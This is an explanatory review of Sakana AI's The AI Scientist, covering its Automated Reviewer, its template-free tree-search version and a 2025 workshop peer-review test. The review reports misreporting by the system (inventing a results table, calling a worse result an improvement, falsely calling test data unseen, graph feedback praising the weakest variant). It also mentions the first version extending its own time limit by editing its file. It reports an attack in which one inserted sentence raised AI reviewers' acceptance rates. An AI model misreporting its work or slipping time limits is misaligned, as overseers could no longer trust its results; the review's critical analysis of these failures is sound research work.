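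Lu and colleagues report that the Automated Reviewer's F1 score is significantly higher than the human one (p < 0.001), but this is weak evidence that the software reviews better than people. A program that accepted every ICLR paper would also beat the human committee's 0.49, because the ICLR sets contain a larger share of accepted papers than the set the committee reviewed. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the two groups of papers could explain the higher score.

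The comparison uses two conferences because ICLR is the only major machine learning conference that publishes all its decisions, and NeurIPS ran the only recent experiment with two committees. *The Review Lottery* (2026) offers some support for applying the NeurIPS result to ICLR. It estimates the randomness of ICLR's decisions by simulating pairs of committees, and its simulation for 2021 closely matches the disagreement that NeurIPS measured.

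A bigger concern is that Lu and colleagues had different versions of the accepted and rejected papers. They had the original submissions of rejected papers but only the final copies of accepted ones, which the authors had revised after acceptance. The Automated Reviewer may therefore have had an easier task than the second NeurIPS committee, which judged the same versions as the first committee.

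The 2024 preprint also reports that two human reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.14, whereas GPT-4o's score had a correlation of 0.18 with the average human score. Lu and colleagues took this as a sign that the model agrees with the average reviewer more closely than reviewers agree with each other. But an average contains less noise than a single score, so anyone's scores will tend to correlate better with it. If pairs of reviewers correlate at 0.14, a typical human reviewer should correlate at about 0.21 with the average of three others, which is slightly better than GPT-4o's 0.18.

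All of these tests also use papers written by people, but the tool's main job is to grade papers written by a machine. Human authors rarely invent a table of results or describe a worse result as an improvement by accident, and The AI Scientist did both. A reviewer that predicts ICLR's decisions fairly well can still miss such faults.

### What one sentence in the prompt can do

Lu and colleagues tried other models, prompts and techniques before choosing the final design. These are the main results from the Nature supplement:

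| Variant | False positive rate | False negative rate | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, one review, basic prompt | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Told to accept when uncertain | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Told to reject when uncertain | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| With figures, read by a vision-language model | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| With one round of self-revision | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
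| With one example review | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Five reviews and an area chair (final design) | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o instead of o4-mini | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of o4-mini | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

An encouraging instruction nearly doubled the false positive rate, to 0.88, and the reviewer accepted almost every paper. The opposite instruction cut the rate to 0.18, about the same as the human committee's. Lu and colleagues say that neither instruction brought a meaningful improvement, which is fair if the goal is balanced accuracy. But the cautious version is arguably the better tool for grading machine-written papers. Its false negative rate was lower than the committee's (0.41 against 0.52), and its overall accuracy was within a point of the committee's.

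The supplement gives another example of how much the prompt's wording affects the Automated Reviewer's decisions. With its usual prompt, it rejected all three papers that Lu and colleagues sent to the 2025 workshop. After they adjusted the prompt to a workshop's standards, it accepted only the one that the human reviewers favoured.

The final design did best in these trials, but the margins of error on balanced accuracy are about 0.10 to 0.13, so most of the differences could be due to chance. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.69 in the larger test on papers from the same years. This often happens when researchers try many variants on a small sample and pick the best, because the best score is usually partly luck. Different techniques seemed to help in the 2024 trials with GPT-4o, where self-revision and an example review each added about two percentage points and combining five reviews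 made little difference to accuracy.

In these trials, o4-mini was far more lenient with human papers than GPT-4o was, yet the Nature version reports lower scores for the template-based papers than the 2024 version did. Reassuringly, the newer reviewer seems to separate the system's papers from human ones more sharply, although the prompts changed along with the model.

### What studies in 2026 found about AI reviewers

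Language models have improved a great deal since o4-mini came out in April 2025, and the strongest recent evidence for AI reviewing comes from much newer models. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared 134 expert reviews of 124 papers with reviews by Claude Opus 4.8. The papers came from a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, judged the reviews blind.

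The AI review won in 87 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the comparison. It also made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews did. Because an AI judge may favor AI prose, King and Worthington repeated the test with the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style and asked former journal editors to judge a sample. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the editors also preferred the AI reviews in a large majority of cases.

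Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, calls the study's methodology flawed. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts it as a limited demonstration that AI can help authors improve papers, but argues that deciding what to publish still requires an accountable editor. The Harvard service tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular journal's standard, which is the kind of judgement the Automated Reviewer exists to make. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the papers improved after revision.

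Other comparisons of human and AI reviews have produced conflicting results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in the medical journal BMJ Open, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors rated AI reviews higher than human ones on five of seven criteria.

Preferences do not show whether a reviewer finds mistakes. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* by planting 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a slightly changed number to an abstract that contradicts the paper. Twelve AI systems reviewed both the altered papers and clean copies, and a panel of three language models decided which errors each review had caught.

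With a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 64% of the errors in the machine learning papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11%. Detailed instructions raised these figures to 81%, 72% and 51%. The best systems caught 91% of the numerical errors, so a current model with a good prompt would probably notice that 0.093 is worse than 0.090. No system found more than 60% of the misrepresented citations.

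OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found fewer than 2% of the errors in the machine learning papers. A model can evidently learn to write like a conference reviewer without learning to check a paper. Lu and colleagues validated the Automated Reviewer by showing that it agreed with past decisions, but this agreement does not establish that it can spot errors.

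For most systems, under 10% of the problems they raised were false alarms, but on the machine learning papers, the panel found that 67% of the leading systems' mathematical complaints were wrong. Zubeldia and colleagues had a person check the scoring for only one paper. They did not test human reviewers, so the benchmark cannot compare people with machines. It also leaves out novelty and significance, which conference reviewers have to judge.

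AI reviewers also remain easy to sway. Ananya (2026), in the Science News article *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, presents AI as a possible answer to the crisis in peer review, but one that brings its own problems. Torres (2026), in *No. 034* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, describes a test in which Bastien Le Guellec and Su Hwan Kim had four models review 200 published papers. When they added one sentence saying that the manuscript had already been revised once, without changing the papers themselves, the acceptance rate rose from 4% to 18%. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, it rose from 15.5% to 68.5%.

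This weakness would matter most if The AI Scientist learned from its reviews, as its full design allows, because it could gradually favor whatever the reviewer overrates. *AppliedScientist* (2026), which describes a system that revises papers in response to AI reviews, likewise argues that a stronger AI scientist does not make the revision loop reliable if the reviewer keeps rewarding the wrong changes. The template-based runs avoided this risk because they did not use the feedback.

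## The second version, 2025: writing its own code and searching a tree of experiments

In the template-based version, every idea started as a change to a program that a person had written. For example, the denoising paper could only use dots on a plane, because the diffusion template contained no other data and the system could not download any. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the template. This version starts from a broad topic, decides what to study, and then writes a program.

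The template had also given the system working code and a baseline with known results. The template-free version has to produce both itself, and much of its added machinery serves that purpose. Sakana AI says the change gives the system much more freedom to investigate any broadly defined topic in AI research. People still guide it, but through general prompts that work for many topics, such as instructions on how to use a graphics processor, how to save data and in what order to do the research.

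### Ideas as short proposals

A person gives the system a description of a research area, such as a workshop's call for papers. A language model then writes a proposal in the style of a grant application, with a title, a short hypothesis, related work, an abstract, a list of experiments, and the main risks. The proposal no longer includes the model's own ratings of novelty, feasibility and interest, which had carried little information.

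The model now searches the literature while it develops an idea. In each round, it either sends a query to Semantic Scholar or finalises the proposal. Lu and colleagues tell it to search at least once before finalising, though a single poor search satisfies this rule. The results appear in its next prompt, so it can revise the idea to differ from what it found. In the template-based version, the model searched after generating the idea and could use the results only to approve or reject it.

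The prompt also still requires that the work can start from "the provided codebase", though only the first version provided one.

A proposal is written before any code, so it can describe more than the experiments end up covering. The proposal for the paper that later passed workshop review included tests on machine translation, but the paper used only synthetic arithmetic expressions.

### Four stages and what ends them

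A component called the experiment progress manager divides the work into four stages. Each stage runs its own search, and the best experiment from one stage becomes the starting point of the next.

| Stage | Work | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary investigation | Write a simple prototype of the idea | A prototype runs without errors |
| 2. Hyperparameter tuning | Turn the prototype into a solid baseline | Two different published conditions (see below) |
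| 3. Research agenda | Carry out the main experiments | The budget runs out |
| 4. Ablation studies | Run ablations on the method | The budget runs out |

The Nature paper and its supplement give different conditions for ending stage 2. According to the Methods section, the stage ends when the training curves have levelled off and the code has run successfully on at least two datasets. According to the Supplementary Information, it ends when the generated code outperforms the baseline model. A language model defines the measures for this comparison right after the idea phase.

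Different projects could advance depending on which condition is used. A method that trains stably on two datasets but does worse than the baseline could meet the first condition and fail the second. One lucky run on a single dataset could meet the second and fail the first. Yamada and colleagues gave the first condition in 2025, and it also fits the published example runs better, because both added a second dataset around this point.

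Stage 3 has an extra check in the 2025 description. If experiments finish much faster than their time limit, the system suggests making them more complex. Running time is a crude measure of how ambitious an experiment is, but the check can help move the system beyond toy problems.

### AIDE, the search behind the search

The tree search comes from AIDE, an agent by the company Weco AI that builds machine learning programs. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, treat this work as an optimisation problem. Among all possible programs $\mathcal{S}$, the agent looks for

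$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} h(s),$$

where $h(s)$ is a single number that measures how good program $s$ is, such as its accuracy on data held back from training.

AIDE keeps every program it has tried in a tree $T$. Each new program $s_n$ is a node, joined to the program $s$ that it modifies. One step of the search looks like this:

$$s_n = f\big(s,\, \Sigma(T_{n-1})\big), \qquad v_n = h(s_n), \qquad s \leftarrow \pi(T_n).$$

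Here $f$ is the language model that writes the code, and $\Sigma$ is a short summary of earlier attempts and their scores. The agent runs the new program to get its score $v_n$, adds it to the tree, and uses the rule $\pi$ to pick the program to work on next. The rule is simple:

- If the tree has too few first drafts, write another one from scratch.
- Otherwise, if there is a broken program that has not used up its repair attempts, try to fix it. According to *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025), AIDE picks one at random from the broken programs at the ends of branches.
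- Otherwise, improve the best working program by making exactly one change, so that its effect is easy to measure.

AIDE keeps prompts short by giving the model one program to work on and a summary of the rest. Many agents instead add every past action to the prompt until it is too long for the model.

This structure greatly improved the results of 2024's models. On the easier part of MLE-bench, a set of past contests from the data science site Kaggle that OpenAI compiled, the model o1-preview earned medals in 7.6% of contests on its own and 36.4% with AIDE. In tests by the evaluator METR on AI research tasks, AIDE did better than human experts within six hours, but the experts caught up when they had longer. Jiang and colleagues think the experts caught up because AIDE always builds on its current best program. It can get stuck with a program that no small change improves, even if a completely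 different approach would do better.

Unlike a Kaggle contest, a research question has no official score. A study can be valuable because it shows that a method fails, and the most accurate program is not necessarily the best test of a hypothesis. Yamada and colleagues therefore kept the tree but replaced the score in the selection rule with a language model's assessment of the measurements, the course of training and the quality of the graphs.

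### How the tree grows

The template-free version repeats the following cycle within each stage:

1. The system selects several nodes to extend. With a set probability it picks a buggy node, and otherwise it picks the working node that a language model judges most promising.
2. For each selected node, a language model writes a short plan and a complete Python program, which either repairs the old program or improves it.
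3. The system runs all the new programs in parallel, for at most one hour each. If a program crashes, the system saves the error message, marks the node as buggy and ends its cycle there.
4. If a program finishes, the system writes a second script that turns the saved results into graphs.
5. A vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, criticises the graphs. If it finds a problem, such as a missing legend or a misleading plot, the system marks the node as buggy. Otherwise the node counts as non-buggy.
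6. The new nodes join the tree, and the cycle starts again.

When the stage ends, a language model compares the nodes at the tips of the branches and chooses one as the root of the next stage's tree. The system abandons the other branches.

The system can abandon a branch and return to an earlier program within the same stage. In the denoising paper, a tree search could have gone back to the simple version with equal weights, which did best on the dinosaur dataset, and tried something else.

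The system no longer uses Aider, which edited parts of an existing file. Instead, the model rewrites the whole program each time, and the program must fit in one file and one response. The response, which also includes the plan, was limited to 8,192 tokens with the coding model used in the workshop runs and 20,000 with its successor. This is enough for small, self-contained experiments but not for large codebases.

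Before the system improves a working program, a language model reads the code and the results, identifies the biggest problem and suggests a fix. Lu and colleagues instruct the model never to mention a lack of statistical rigour "because we'll take care of that later". The system then rewrites the code to follow the suggestion.

"Buggy" means more here than it does in ordinary programming. A correct experiment with unlabelled axes counts as buggy, and the system may use another node to fix the graph. A program that runs smoothly and draws tidy graphs counts as non-buggy even if it tests the wrong thing. Only the code critic or the model that ranks the nodes might detect that mistake, and neither decides whether a node is labelled buggy.

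The experimental journal is now a structured record that software can read. It stores everything about a node, including its plan, code, any error messages, running time, measurements, graphs and critiques. A separate driver program launches the experiments and monitors the time limit, so an experiment should no longer be able to gain time by editing its own file, as happened in the first version.

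### Nodes with special jobs

Most nodes repair or improve a program, but four types have a narrower purpose:

- **Hyperparameter nodes** try different settings in stage 2, such as another learning rate. The system keeps a list of settings it has tested so that it does not repeat them.
- **Ablation nodes** change or remove one part of the method in stage 4. The system keeps a similar list for these.
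- **Replication nodes** run the same experiment again with different random seeds.
- **Aggregation nodes** run no new experiment. They combine the results of the replications into graphs with a mean and a standard deviation.

If a hyperparameter or ablation node fails, the system creates a debug node to repair it.

Replication addresses one of the worst weaknesses of the denoising paper, which relied on a single run per experiment. Yamada and colleagues write that the system replicates the best experiment at the end of each stage. By then, the search has picked that experiment mostly by comparing single runs, so its good result may just be luck. New runs with other seeds give a fairer figure, as long as the paper reports their mean and leaves out the original run.

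Replication does not remove every effect of luck. The system judges dozens of programs partly by their results on the same held-back data, and some will suit that data by chance, whatever the seed. Researchers usually deal with this by keeping a third portion of the data, the test set, out of the search entirely, as Jiang and colleagues did when they evaluated AIDE. In the template-free version, the prompt's format for saving results has places for training and validation data but none for a test set, so a study has one only if the model happens to write code that uses one.

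### Which model does what

Lu and colleagues divide the work among several models. The Nature paper describes this default setup:

| Job | Model | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing ideas and criticising code | o3 | OpenAI |
| Writing plans and experiment code | Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic |
| Ranking working nodes and reading graphs | GPT-4o | OpenAI |
| Writing the manuscript | A reasoning model such as o1 | OpenAI |
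| Reviewing the paper | o4-mini | OpenAI |

The developers chose the models through small trial runs, and users can replace any of them. The workshop papers came from an earlier setup in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code. The public code defaults to a third set of models, according to codepointer, in *[AI-Scientist-v2] Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*. There, Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs the search, o3-mini writes the code for the graphs, o1-preview writes the paper, and GPT-4o collects citations, reads figures and reviews the result. Anyone who runs the public code unchanged is therefore not testing the system that the Nature paper describes.

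Every stage also has a budget of nodes. The supplement lists the settings for the workshop runs and for a later comparison of language models:

| Setting | Workshop runs | Model comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 21 nodes | 16 or 20 nodes |
| Stage 2 | 12 nodes | 16 or 20 nodes |
| Stage 3 | 12 nodes | 16 nodes |
| Stage 4 | 12 nodes | 16 nodes |
| Total | 57 nodes | 64 to 72 nodes |
| Probability of choosing a buggy node | 1.0 | 0.2 |
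| Maximum debug depth | 3 | 4 |
| Time limit per node | 1 hour | 1 hour |

The debug depth limits how many successive repairs the system can attempt on one broken program. With a debug probability of 1.0, the system turned to broken programs first and presumably improved working ones only when nothing was left to repair. With 0.2, it chooses a working program about four times out of five, which leaves more of the budget for research. In the Nature paper, Lu and colleagues found that the generated papers scored higher when the search had more nodes.

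If all 57 nodes in a workshop run used their full hour, the system would have to run at least four at a time to finish within 15 hours. The Methods section of the Nature publication gives a typical range of several hours to over 15 hours per paper, but the supplement describes 15 hours as a limit that the developers set.

### Where the data come from

A template came with its own data, so the template-free version needs another source. It can download datasets from Hugging Face, often with a single line of code. In the prompt, Lu and colleagues give the exact code for loading ten example datasets, which include handwritten digits, small photographs, satellite images, film reviews and mathematics questions. If a dataset isn't on Hugging Face, a person can download it to the computer and add instructions to the prompt.

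Yamada and colleagues call the approach somewhat ad hoc because the one-line command does not work for every dataset. The list also probably steers the research, because a model told to get something simple running first has good reason to pick a dataset whose loading code it already has. If it finds no suitable data, it can make its own, since the prompt explicitly allows synthetic data.

### A tree on shortcut learning

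The Nature paper includes a tree from a real run on shortcut learning, in which a neural network gets the right answers for the wrong reason. For example, a network meant to recognise cows may learn to recognise grass instead, because most photographs of cows contain grass. The system proposed that shortcuts are often the features a network learns fastest, so it tested whether slowing down learning in certain weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) would make the network rely less on shortcuts.

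Stage 1 began with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The root node gave the digits a colour bias, so a network could classify most images correctly by colour while ignoring shape. This is a good first test because the dataset is small and the shortcut is known in advance.

Another node on the digits balanced all the combinations of colour and digit, so that none was missing from the training or test data. This sounds like housekeeping, but it can decide whether a study of shortcuts works at all. A common measure in this field is

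$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\; \frac{\text{correct answers in group } g}{\text{images in group } g},$$

where each group $g$ is one combination, such as red sevens. A network that relies on colour fails on the rare combinations, even if its average accuracy is high. If a group is empty, the fraction is undefined, and the experiment cannot show how the network handles that combination.

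In **Stage 2**, the system tuned how strongly the method suppresses the fast-learning features, using early stopping, which ends training when results stop improving. It also improved the graphs. Another node fixed a crash during training, made the shortcut more pronounced, and added CelebA, a large set of photographs of celebrities. This gave the tree the second dataset that the condition in the Methods section requires.

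In **Stage 3**, the system added Waterbirds, a dataset that researchers built to study shortcuts. It shows land birds and water birds on backgrounds that usually match, so a network can guess the type of bird from the scenery. In one node, the system replaced uneven data splits with stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of the groups the same in each part of the data. It also switched to a ResNet, a common image network, pretrained on other pictures. In another node, it fixed an error that occurred when the program tried to store images in a table.

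**Stage 4** ran the ablations, which varied settings such as the length of the warm-up period, the penalty's strength and the way the penalty adapts during training.

The system moved from coloured digits to faces to birds, as a careful researcher might, and much of the work in between consisted of ordinary repairs. But it may have had help choosing the data. Lu and colleagues list CelebA and Waterbirds separately from the datasets that came through Hugging Face, which suggests that a person had stored them locally and described them in the prompt. In that case, the system picked them from what people had provided rather than discovering for itself that they were suitable.

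### A second run, with its results

The published tree shows the step taken at each node but not the results. The supplement describes another run on shortcuts and includes its measurements, which show more about how well the stages work.

The idea in this run was Attribute–Jacobian Regularization (AJR), which trains a network to ignore a suspicious feature such as colour. The program blends each image between colour and grey, with a number $\alpha$ that sets the mixture. It then adds a penalty to the usual loss $\ell$:

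$$\ell_{\text{AJR}} = \ell + \lambda \left\lVert \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \alpha} \right\rVert^2.$$

The derivative measures how much the loss changes when the colour changes slightly. If the network ignores colour, the derivative is zero and so is the penalty. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

In stage 1, three prototypes on coloured digits reached worst-group accuracies of 69.6%, 94.9% and 95.6%. In its summary, the system called the 69.6% result a significant improvement, although its list of key results included no figure for ordinary training. The wide spread suggests that implementation details mattered a great deal.

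In stage 2, the system tuned ordinary training as well as AJR, which made the comparison fairer, and added Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. AJR had no clear advantage in these results. It was slightly better on the digits (95.4% against 94.4%) and slightly worse on the clothes (31.1% against 31.5%).

Stage 3 tested three new variants of AJR and added CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. On the digits and the clothes, every method scored 100% in every group, including ordinary training. These tests were too easy to separate the methods. The perfect scores on the clothes are also suspicious, because the worst group had been at 31% one stage earlier. The colour may have given away the right answer in the test images too. Only CIFAR-10 produced a usable comparison:

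| Method on CIFAR-10 | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.2% | 80.9% | 10.3 points |
| AJR, linear schedule | 91.7% | 81.5% | 10.2 points |
| AJR, cosine schedule | 90.1% | 79.8% | 10.3 points |
| AJR, multi-scale | 86.7% | 71.1% | 15.6 points |

The multi-scale variant was clearly the worst, and the correct numbers were stored in the same node as the feedback on the graphs. Yet that feedback praised the variant for a smaller gap and concluded that CIFAR-10 "highlights the strengths of the Multi-Scale approach". Another comment on the same graphs mentioned slightly negative results on CIFAR-10, so the feedback was also inconsistent.

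GPT-4o, which reads the graphs, is old by the standards of late 2026, and a newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes. But the design makes each mistake more harmful, because the system feeds its readings of the graphs into later prompts, including the one for writing the paper. The model writing the paper may then follow a fluent but wrong description even when the prompt also contains the right numbers. A simple program that compared the descriptions with the stored measurements would have caught this error.

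The system ran ten ablations in stage 4. Lu and colleagues print one, which compares four ways of setting $\lambda$ during training. Its overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 44%, while every method in stage 3 had reached at least 86%. This drop suggests that the task or the network had also changed, so the ablation does little to explain why the methods in stage 3 behaved as they did.

Lu and colleagues chose this run to illustrate the output of each stage, and one run cannot show how often such problems occur. But it does show that a project can pass through all four stages without establishing that its method works. The system has to carry out the usual parts of a study, but the rules for advancing don't require those parts to answer the original question.

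### From the tree to a manuscript

After stage 4, a language model condenses the journal into summaries of the baseline, the main experiments and the ablations. In another step, called plot aggregation, a model writes one script for all the figures in the paper. Lu and colleagues tell the model to load the measurements from the saved files and not to invent data. It may place up to three related graphs side by side, and it must leave out figures where a table would be clearer. The script handles each figure separately, so an error in one does not stop the others.

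Instead of filling in the LaTeX file section by section, the template-free version writes the complete manuscript in one pass, from the original idea, the summaries, the plotting script and the descriptions of the figures. It then revises the whole text in several rounds. In each round, the model receives a list of concrete problems to check:

- errors that a LaTeX checking program has found
- figures that exist but do not appear in the text, and references to figures that do not exist
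- figures that appear in both the main text and the appendix
- the current length of the paper and the page limit
- comments from the vision-language model on the figures and their captions.

For these comments, the vision-language model receives a picture of each figure with its caption, the paper's abstract and the passages that mention the figure. It checks whether the caption matches the picture and whether the text explains the figure properly. This is an improvement on the first version, which described its figures without seeing them, although the AJR run shows that the system can still misread a graph.

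The developers can also adapt the writing prompt to the venue. For the ICLR workshop, which invited papers about ideas that had not worked, they set a four-page limit and told the model that negative, unexpected or inconclusive results were valid contributions. This instruction may discourage the model from presenting a worse result as an "improvement", as it did in the denoising paper. It also suits a system whose experiments often fail to support its ideas.

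## The 2025 peer-review test at a conference workshop

The workshop was "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB), part of ICLR 2025. Its organisers wanted papers on why deep learning methods disappoint on real problems. Three papers by the template-free version went through the workshop's peer review. Lu and colleagues liken this to a Turing test for an AI scientist, because the reviewers judged the system's work under the same blind procedure as everyone else's.

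### How the test worked

The ICLR leadership and the workshop organisers agreed to the experiment beforehand. UBC's research ethics board also approved it, since the reviewers were in effect its human subjects. Sakana AI explains in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that the team settled on three papers after talking to the organisers, to avoid overburdening the reviewers. The workshop had 43 submissions, including those three. The team did not try any other venue, so the result is not the best of several attempts.

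Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing such papers. The warning may have lowered scores by making reviewers more suspicious, but the opt-out may have raised them by letting the people most opposed to AI-written papers decline to review them.

The team also agreed in advance to withdraw all three papers after the reviews, whatever the scores, because researchers had not yet decided whether AI-generated papers belong in the same venues as human-written ones. Because of the withdrawal, the organisers skipped the meta-review. When the team says that a paper "passed peer review", it means that the average score was above the workshop's usual threshold. Sakana AI acknowledges that a meta-reviewer could in theory still have rejected the paper, although the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. ICBINB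 also had no rebuttal stage, so the system never had to answer reviewers' questions.

### From 161 ideas to three submissions

The three papers came out of a much larger batch. Lu and colleagues give these numbers in the Nature supplement:

| Submitted paper | Ideas to choose from | Experiment runs | Complete drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 25 core machine learning ideas | 8 | 24 |
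| Label noise | The same 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 applied ideas | 16 | 6 |
| Total | 161 | 30 | 37 |

In 2025, Yamada and colleagues had written of roughly twenty ideas in each batch, which is far below the later figure for applied ideas.

People chose what to keep at three points:

1. **Ideas.** They checked whether an idea fitted the call for papers and whether current language models could realistically carry it out.
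2. **Experiments.** They discarded a run if the code had errors, if the experiment did not match the hypothesis, or if either of the first two stages of the tree search had produced no working program.
3. **Drafts.** They looked for citations that had turned into question marks, missing or duplicated figures, unclear legends, and papers that were too long or too short.

The applied paper needed more help from the team, which rewrote the prompt to steer the system toward fields such as finance, agriculture and public health. The team also picked several real-world datasets from Kaggle, including one of crop pests and one of chest X-rays, because the system had trouble finding such data on its own. The team then chose the one idea among the 136 that suited the pest photographs, downloaded that dataset by hand and cut it to a tenth of its size to speed up the experiments.

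Nobody edited the ideas, code, results, figures or text of the three papers. Lu and colleagues therefore argue that the selection affects only the cost, because without it the system would have produced the same three papers along with many others. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives peer review, not how often it does so. They compare their role to that of a professor who reviews many students' work and decides what is ready to submit.

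This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that a machine wrote the paper, but a weaker one to the objection that choosing is part of research. A professor who decides which project to fund and which result to publish is usually named as an author too. Lu and colleagues list "taste", the ability to tell which directions and which strange results are worth pursuing, among the things the system lacks. In this test, people supplied some of that judgement. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, called the results "a bit misleading" in EMEA Tribune's *Sakana claims its AI-generated paper passed peer review*.

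Selection also changes what the outcome says about the system. Suppose each draft has a probability $p$ of being good enough for the workshop, and the team always recognises a good one. The chance of having at least one good draft among $n$ is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 5%, the chance of getting at least one acceptable draft is 71% with 24 drafts, 30% with seven and 26% with six. The paper that did well was chosen from 24 drafts. The real effect of choosing among drafts was probably smaller, because drafts from the same experiment resemble each other and people do not always spot the best one. Still, a system that rarely writes an acceptable paper could have produced this result. Reviewers never saw the other 34 drafts, so the success rate of one in three applies only to the selected papers.

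The team could have answered much of this objection by letting the Automated Reviewer choose which drafts to submit. Yamada and colleagues also mention an alternative they did not want, sending every draft to the workshop. That would have nearly doubled the number of submissions.

### The scores

Reviewers gave the paper on compositional regularization a 6, a 7 and a 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, more than twice the main conference's rate, so the paper scored well above the acceptance threshold. The other two papers scored below it.

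The team also reviewed all three papers, once by the standards of a workshop and once by those of a conference:

| Paper | Workshop reviewers | Team's score as a workshop paper | Team's score as a conference paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 6, 7, 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Label noise | 3 and 3 in the two published reviews | 3 | 2 |
| Pest detection | Below the bar | 3 | 2 |

A 6 on the workshop's form means "marginally above acceptance threshold", while a 5 on the NeurIPS scale, which the team used, means borderline acceptance. So the team and two of the three reviewers rated the best paper about the same. According to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*, Jeff Clune and other experts consider the paper mediocre.

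### What the successful paper was about

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A person who understands "red ball" and "blue cup" will also understand "red cup" the first time they hear it. Neural networks often fail at this, even when they have learned each part well.

The AI Scientist's idea was to encourage the ability through regularization, a penalty added to the loss like the one in the AJR run. It used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory called the hidden state. For an input of $T$ symbols, the paper defines the penalty as

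$$L_{\text{comp}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert h_{t+1}-h_t\rVert^2,$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state after the symbol at position $t$. The penalty is large when the memory jumps from one symbol to the next. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{main}} + \lambda L_{\text{comp}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{main}}$ is the squared error of the network's answers, and $\lambda$ is again the penalty's weight. The paper's only justification is that smaller changes in the hidden state should encourage "additive representations", which it calls a simple form of compositionality.

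The network had to compute arithmetic expressions such as "3+4" or "7*2", and any answer within 0.5 counted as correct. It was trained on 1,000 random expressions and tested on 200 more. Without the penalty, it got about 84% of the test right. Raising $\lambda$ reduced the penalty term as intended, but accuracy did not improve and sometimes fell. Accuracy also dropped when the expressions had more operators, with or without the penalty. The AI Scientist concluded that this kind of regularization is probably not enough to produce compositional generalization and may conflict with the main task.

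The reviewer who gave a 7 found the idea interesting and the baseline good, thought the ablations revealed why the penalty did not work, and considered the finding about operators important. A second reviewer, who gave a 6, called the paper a great example of the difficulties that such approaches run into, but reported a confidence of 2, which on the form means that they quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. The third reviewer did not respond when the team asked for permission to publish the review. The reviewers also wanted a better explanation of why the penalty should help, and experiments with other networks and tasks.

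### What the code did

The team then compared the paper with its code and published what it found. The penalty in the code does not act on the hidden state. It acts on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each symbol before the LSTM reads it. With $e_3$ as the embedding of the symbol 3, the penalty for "3+4" is really proportional to

$$\lVert e_+-e_3\rVert^2+\lVert e_4-e_+\rVert^2.$$

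This is a different method, and it makes even less sense as a way to encourage compositionality. A symbol has the same embedding wherever it appears, so the penalty pulls the embeddings of digits and operators closer together. If all the embeddings became identical, the penalty would be zero and the network could no longer distinguish 3+4 from 7*2. The network can also lower the penalty by shrinking every embedding and enlarging the weights applied to them, which leaves its calculations unchanged. A falling penalty is therefore not evidence that the network is learning to combine parts, although the paper treats it as such.

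The version in the paper has a similar flaw, as the blog Idle Words pointed out in *The Promises and Pitfalls of AI Scientists* (2025). A hidden state that never changed would satisfy the penalty perfectly while ignoring the input. The blogger, a machine learning researcher, judged the paper much more harshly than the team did, giving it 2 out of 10 and reporting obvious flaws found within about five minutes.

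A more basic problem was that some test expressions also appeared in the training data. The program drew both sets at random from the same small pool and never removed duplicates, although The AI Scientist wrote that the 200 test expressions were "not seen during training". When Lu and colleagues generated the data ten times with addition and multiplication, about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set on average.

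Even this figure is probably too low. With two operators and the digits 1 to 9, only $9 \times 9 \times 2 = 162$ expressions exist. The chance that a given test expression turns up at least once among 1,000 random training expressions is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{162}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.998.$$

Almost every test item should therefore also be in the training data. The 57% probably comes from counting each repeated expression only once. A test set of 200 random draws contains only about 115 different expressions, and 115 divided by 200 is 57%. All four operators together give 324 possible expressions, and the overlap would still be about 95%.

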